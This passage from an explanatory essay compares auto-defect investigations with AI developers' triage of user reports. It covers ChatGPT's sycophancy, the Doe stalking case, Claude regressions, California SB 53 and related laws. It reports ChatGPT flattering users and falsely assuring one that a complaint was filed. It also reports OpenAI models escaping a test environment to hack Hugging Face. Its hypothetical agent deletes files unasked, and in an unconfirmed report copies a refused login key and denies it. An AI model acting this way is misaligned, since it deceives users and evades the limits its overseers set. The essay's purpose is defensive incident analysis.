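Altman wrote on X that there could be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". This probably explains many of the cases, just as driver error probably explains many of Toyota's. With 800 million users, ChatGPT will talk to many people who are already ill, and some of their crises would have happened without it. But mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's users are typical, that would be 40 million to 120 million people, although most of them will never have a crisis.

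A user's vulnerability also doesn't rule out a fault in the product. The National Academies committee that reviewed the Toyota cases advised investigators to ask whether a car's design had contributed to a driver's mistake, and the same question applies to ChatGPT. The best evidence that ChatGPT's design mattered comes from tests of GPT-5, the less flattering model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than its predecessor at detecting mental health problems, and the MIT lab found it significantly better in simulated crises. These tests compared the models' answers and did not measure whether fewer users became ill, but they showed that OpenAI could make ChatGPT's answers safer by changing the model.

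After OpenAI described the affected users as fragile, its safety staff kept investigating, built the new model and estimated how many people were at risk. But the company also faced commercial pressure in the other direction. In October 2025 Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. That month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Daily return visits had also counted in HH's favor.

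The idea of misuse did more to hold back inquiry because it shaped what OpenAI looked for. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and the investigators were looking for criminals and propagandists. A man whom ChatGPT had convinced that he was a genius was doing nothing wrong, so neither the tests nor the investigations would have identified him.

Some OpenAI employees had seen this kind of risk years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, worried about vulnerable people who had grown attached to Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. She tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, but four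 years passed before OpenAI first studied how its own chatbot affected users' emotional well-being. Krueger later said that some of the harm had been foreseen.

If Doe's allegations are true, the man misused ChatGPT, because OpenAI's policies prohibit harassment and scoring people by their personal traits. A carmaker that correctly blames the driver usually has nothing to repair, but an AI developer that finds misuse can close the account and may also need to change the model. According to the complaint, ChatGPT accepted the man's one-sided story and gave him an integrity score of 96 percent, compared with 26 percent for Doe.

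By Doe's account, OpenAI agreed that her report was serious and then did nothing. The company does not appear to have dismissed it as the work of a vulnerable user or as a false accusation. OpenAI gave an explanation only when it ended its August inquiry, telling the man that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his account. Two days later, he sent the company a link to a report that named a woman and scored her, and its staff asked him to check that he had logged in to the right account.

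## How AI developers can sort ambiguous reports of dangerous behavior

Most emails about a lost subscription involve nothing more serious, but a few do. AI developers need a way to notice those few without having a person read every message in full. The car and AI cases both offer evidence on how to do this.

| Case | What people reported | How staff labeled it | What was true | What settled it | How long it took |
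|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM ignition switch | The car shut off when a knee hit the key | An inconvenience | The key turned too easily, which also cut power to the air bags | A comparison of old and new switches | Almost 11 years, from the first complaints to the recall |
| Toyota floor mats | The car stayed at high speed after the driver let up | A badly fitted mat, with no defect in the car | The mat trapped a pedal whose design made this easy | Inspections and tests, then the San Diego crash | About three years, from 2006 to the pedal recall |
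| Toyota parking lot crashes | The car surged and the brakes did nothing | Driver error, or outside the inquiry's scope | Almost always driver error | Brake tests and event data recorders | About seven years, from the 2004 investigation to the 2011 findings |
| Claude, 2025 | Answers got worse, though other users saw no change | Normal variation | Three separate faults | Engineers traced the faults to particular changes | 42 days |
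| Claude Code, 2026 | The tool had become forgetful and less intelligent | Normal variation, or users' settings | Three product changes, and possibly another cause | Examples that staff could reproduce, and broader tests | 47 days |
| ChatGPT, spring 2025 | ChatGPT understood them as no person had; later, it flattered everyone | New behavior; later, fragile users | Updates had made ChatGPT more flattering | Users' examples of absurd flattery | About a month to the rollback, and five to a safer model |
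| *Doe v. OpenAI* | A man was using ChatGPT to stalk her | "Extremely serious," then no action | No court has decided | Nothing yet | Nearly five months until OpenAI suspended the account |

More complaints of the same kind rarely settled who was right. Investigators needed evidence that would differ depending on the answer, such as two switches they could compare or an example they could rerun.

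People studied these cases mostly because someone misjudged them at first. Nobody writes up the thousands of vague reports that staff correctly set aside. Rules drawn from such cases will therefore tend to cause too many investigations, so it matters how much work each rule creates.

### Eight rules for triage

Staff should rank a report by the harm that could follow before asking what probably caused it. GM's engineers called the stalls an inconvenience in 2004, and that label determined how much attention later complaints received. The people who rank reports also shouldn't be the ones with a deadline to meet. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email about weak security. The executives told them the tests had to move quickly so the models could be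 released on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

If staff rank reports by harm, they will spend time on frightening ones that turn out to be mistaken, and users will learn which words get a quick answer. Skeptics can also object that almost any fault could kill someone if staff imagine a long enough chain of events. Staff can limit such speculation by asking what would happen if another user had the same problem in ordinary use. A stall in a parking lot ranks high because another owner's car could stall on a highway, while a clumsy poem ranks low.

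Developers should keep the user's own words with any category code that staff or software assign. ODI's contractors filed a clear description of the GM defect under headlight switches, and auditors could recognize it years later only because NHTSA had kept the text. Developers who keep the text must store and protect messages that may contain medical details or another person's name. Software can now summarize free text for managers who object that they can't count it, but a summary may omit the detail that matters, just as an ODI analyst's notes omitted the Cobalt's ignition position.

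Trooper Keith Young found five complaints about the Cobalt by searching for what had happened to the drivers. Staff at an AI developer should search the same way, across every code, and also by date and model version. Searching by date might have helped Anthropic connect the jump in complaints on August 29, 2025, with that day's traffic change. Such searches take time, which is partly why some of ODI's screeners skipped them. They also turn up coincidences, so staff need to know how many matches an ordinary week produces.

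Staff may lower a report's priority because of a theory about what the system can do, but they should never delete it for that reason. NHTSA's 2004 rule that brakes overcome the engine excluded both parking-lot and highway incidents, although it was right about the former and wrong about some of the latter. A user who complained of a Thai word in the middle of an English answer might have sounded confused, but Claude was producing such words in August 2025.

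If staff keep every such report, their files will fill up with claims that are probably false. Engineers could also fairly object that NHTSA's theory did explain most of the complaints. Staff can address both problems by keeping two counts, one with the doubtful reports and one without, so later readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the theory. The developer can erase a user's personal data on request and still keep an anonymous note that the report existed.

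Before blaming the user, staff should check what the system recorded. Boris Cherny of Anthropic attributed many complaints about Claude Code to users' settings, but when he read transcripts from one user, he found a problem that the lower default setting could not explain. Reading transcripts reduces users' privacy somewhat, but developers can often ask permission first. Anthropic encourages people to send feedback with a bug command in Claude Code or a thumbs-down button in its apps. Logs can also be wrong. A Toyota recorder logged a pressed pedal and an electrical fault the same way if both produced the same voltage. Staff should therefore look for a second record from a different part of the system.

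Staff should not need to know the root cause before they investigate, since finding it is much of an investigation's purpose. ODI's screening chief wanted to know the cause first. The DOT Office of Inspector General also describes a proposal about failing steering that waited more than a year for a decision, although ODI's investigators had recommended opening a case. By contrast, in September 2025 Anthropic's engineers removed from Sonnet 4 the code suspected of causing one of the three faults, as a precaution, even though they had never reproduced that fault in the model.

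This rule will lead to more investigations that find nothing, and investigators without a theory may not know where to look. But their first steps can be small, such as asking the user for a transcript or running the same request on last week's version.

When staff close a case, they should write down the reason and the evidence for it. In 2013 ODI declined to investigate 32 of 56 proposals about light vehicles and didn't document why for 18 of them, so its screeners couldn't learn what their managers thought worth investigating. But good notes take effort. After ODI began requiring screeners to annotate complaints, an internal audit found that about half of the complaints had incorrect annotations or lacked critical information. A company's lawyers may also object that such notes could be used against it in court, but GM's later inquiries suffered because some employees had avoided taking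 notes for much the same reason.

Every issue under watch needs a named person responsible for it and a defined condition for reopening it. ODI listed declined proposals as "monitored" but did not track who was monitoring them. Half of the advanced screeners considered such proposals essentially denied, and one compared resubmitting them to "beating a dead horse".

A specific event is often a better trigger for reopening a case than a number of complaints. In November 2007 NHTSA's panel asked staff to watch for on-road Cobalt crashes in which the air bags failed, and an owner reported one the next month. If a single such report had been enough to reopen the case, NHTSA might have investigated the air bags in early 2008. A watch list of such triggers can grow until staff ignore it, so each entry also needs a review date. The main objection is that managers can use a trigger as an excuse to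 wait for another victim, so they shouldn't leave a potentially deadly issue on watch if a cheap test could settle it.

### A week of reports about an AI agent

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages email and files for office workers. The agent carries out 10 million tasks a week, and in one week users send 1,200 reports about it.

Software ranks the reports by possible harm and puts 60 in the top group because they describe something dangerous or hard to undo. Staff read all 60 in full, which takes 20 hours at 20 minutes each. They also read a random 50 of the other 1,140 and find one that belonged in the top group. That suggests the software misplaced about 23 reports, although an estimate based on one example is very rough. Staff adjust the software and rerun it on the 1,140.

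Fourteen of the 60 reports describe files that the agent deleted without permission. Users filed five of them under storage, four under sync errors, three under ignored instructions and two under "other", so an alert set at ten reports per category would have missed the problem. About four such reports arrive in an ordinary week. If they arrive independently, chance alone would produce 14 or more in about one week in 13,000.

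Nine of the 14 users agree to share their logs. One had approved the deletion and forgotten. The other eight were all using a version the company had released to a tenth of its users that Tuesday. If the version made no difference, the chance that all eight would be using it would be one in 100 million. Staff restore the old version that afternoon, before anyone knows why the new one deletes files. They search the logs automatically for the same deletion command and find 310 affected users, at most 13 of whom had complained.

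Another six users say that the agent emailed a confidential document to an outsider. The possible harm is serious, so staff check these reports the same day. All six share their logs, which show that each user had clicked "approve" on an email addressed to the outsider. The mail server's separate records match the logs, so staff record the cause as user error.

They also ask whether the design contributed, as the National Academies committee recommended after the Toyota cases. In five of the six cases, the approval window showed only the first three recipients and replaced the others, including the outsider, with the words "2 more". The company changes the window to list every recipient.

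Two other reports are more alarming. Both users say that after they refused to give the agent access to a server, it copied a login key, got in anyway and then denied having done so. One user's law firm won't share its logs, and the other user's logs have a 40-second gap. Staff repeat the task 200 times and the agent behaves properly each time, but this shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5 percent. If the agent did this in one task out of 100,000, it would happen 100 times a week, and a set of 200 tests would miss it 99.8 percent of the time.

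Staff think there is only a 2 percent chance that the two users are right, but a real fault could do $20 million of damage, so the expected loss is $400,000. Searching all 10 million tasks for copied keys would cost $30,000, which is worthwhile even if the search has only a one in ten chance of catching a real fault in time to prevent the damage.

The search finds three copied keys, and users had authorized all of them. The agent could still have obtained a key in a way the search would miss, so the case remains undecided. Staff put it on watch under a named engineer and a deputy. They will reopen it if they receive another such report with complete logs, or if the software detects an unauthorized copy of a key. The engineer must review the case in 90 days even if neither happens. Until then, the agent needs a person's approval to use any login key.

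The other 38 reports in the top group have nothing obvious in common. Staff answer them individually and keep them searchable.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

An AI developer may have a record of the whole conversation behind a complaint, while a car's event data recorder stores a few seconds at most. But a conversation can contain a user's medical history or a client's secrets, so reading it intrudes on privacy much more than downloading pedal data does. The record may also be one-sided. In the *Doe* case, ChatGPT allegedly scored a woman's character using only her former boyfriend's account of her.

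Software is also much easier to replace than car parts. GM needed new switches for more than two million cars, while OpenAI restored an earlier version of ChatGPT in about 24 hours. A developer that can undo a change so easily can act on much weaker evidence than a carmaker. However, a rollback won't recover deleted files or end a user's delusion, and it may remove improvements along with the fault. OpenAI chose the version it restored partly to keep such improvements, but that version was still too flattering.

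AI models' answers are also partly random. A mechanic who measures a loose ignition switch will find it loose every time, but Anthropic wrote that with one of its 2025 faults, the same request might work once and fail the next time. Failing to reproduce a complaint is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it would be for a switch. One bad answer is also weak evidence of a new fault, so staff often have to compare failure rates between versions.

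The number of reports could be far greater too. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users sent a report, OpenAI would receive 80,000 a week, more than NHTSA received in all of 2014. People can't read that many closely, so software has to sort them first. An AI model is an obvious choice, but the developer shouldn't rely only on the model that users are complaining about, because a model that flatters people might fail to flag flattery in a transcript.

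A chatbot can also mislead a user about whether the company has received a complaint, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. A developer could prevent such false assurances by giving the chatbot a way to file a report, or by training it to admit that it can't.

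Finally, the person complaining may be the dangerous one, as Doe alleges of the man who persuaded OpenAI to restore his account. Others might file false reports to get a rival banned or to learn what the safety software detects. Staff should therefore check the account itself, whoever is complaining, and they can't always tell that person why they closed a case.

### Published procedures and reporting laws

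Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of what they learned from their 2025 failures. Anthropic promised better tools for tracing users' reports and added a pre-release test for unexpected characters. OpenAI said it might let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback, and it promised to list known limitations with each update. Neither company's explanation covers how staff rank, close or reopen user reports.

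California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents". It also requires them to give the public a way to contact them, but it does not require anyone to act on the messages. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

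State officials said even the hacking of Hugging Face did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the hack it asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

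Developers therefore don't have to pass most ambiguous user reports on to California. Complaints that Claude's code has gotten worse clearly fall outside the law. A suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT involves a death, but a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is not obviously out of its developer's control. The law does not define "loss of control".

| Law | In force in December 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
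|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Almost the same incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Serious incidents, which can include a single death | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |

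California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never investigates its users' reports may never have anything to disclose. New York's 72-hour deadline can start sooner, when the developer learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Many consistent user reports might support that belief before anyone knows the cause. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

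The EU AI Act covers more of the cases discussed here. It counts an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health. If a user went to the hospital with psychosis and the developer had good evidence that its model had contributed, the developer might have to report it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute found no information on any framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents.

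Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that in October 2026 companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump.

California and New York rely heavily on developers to report their own incidents. NHTSA relied on carmakers in much the same way for its early warning data, which ODI's director said ran on an "honor system". One carmaker left out about 1,700 claims of death or injury. ODI's staff had asked the company about inconsistencies by early 2012, but ODI took no enforcement action until the company reported itself in October 2014.

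Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state must review developers' reports, but it does not have to review those from the public. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

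People outside government will see little of this information. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, California must produce a yearly summary of anonymous, combined information. Such a summary would not have helped Trooper Young, who needed to read what individual owners had written about their keys.
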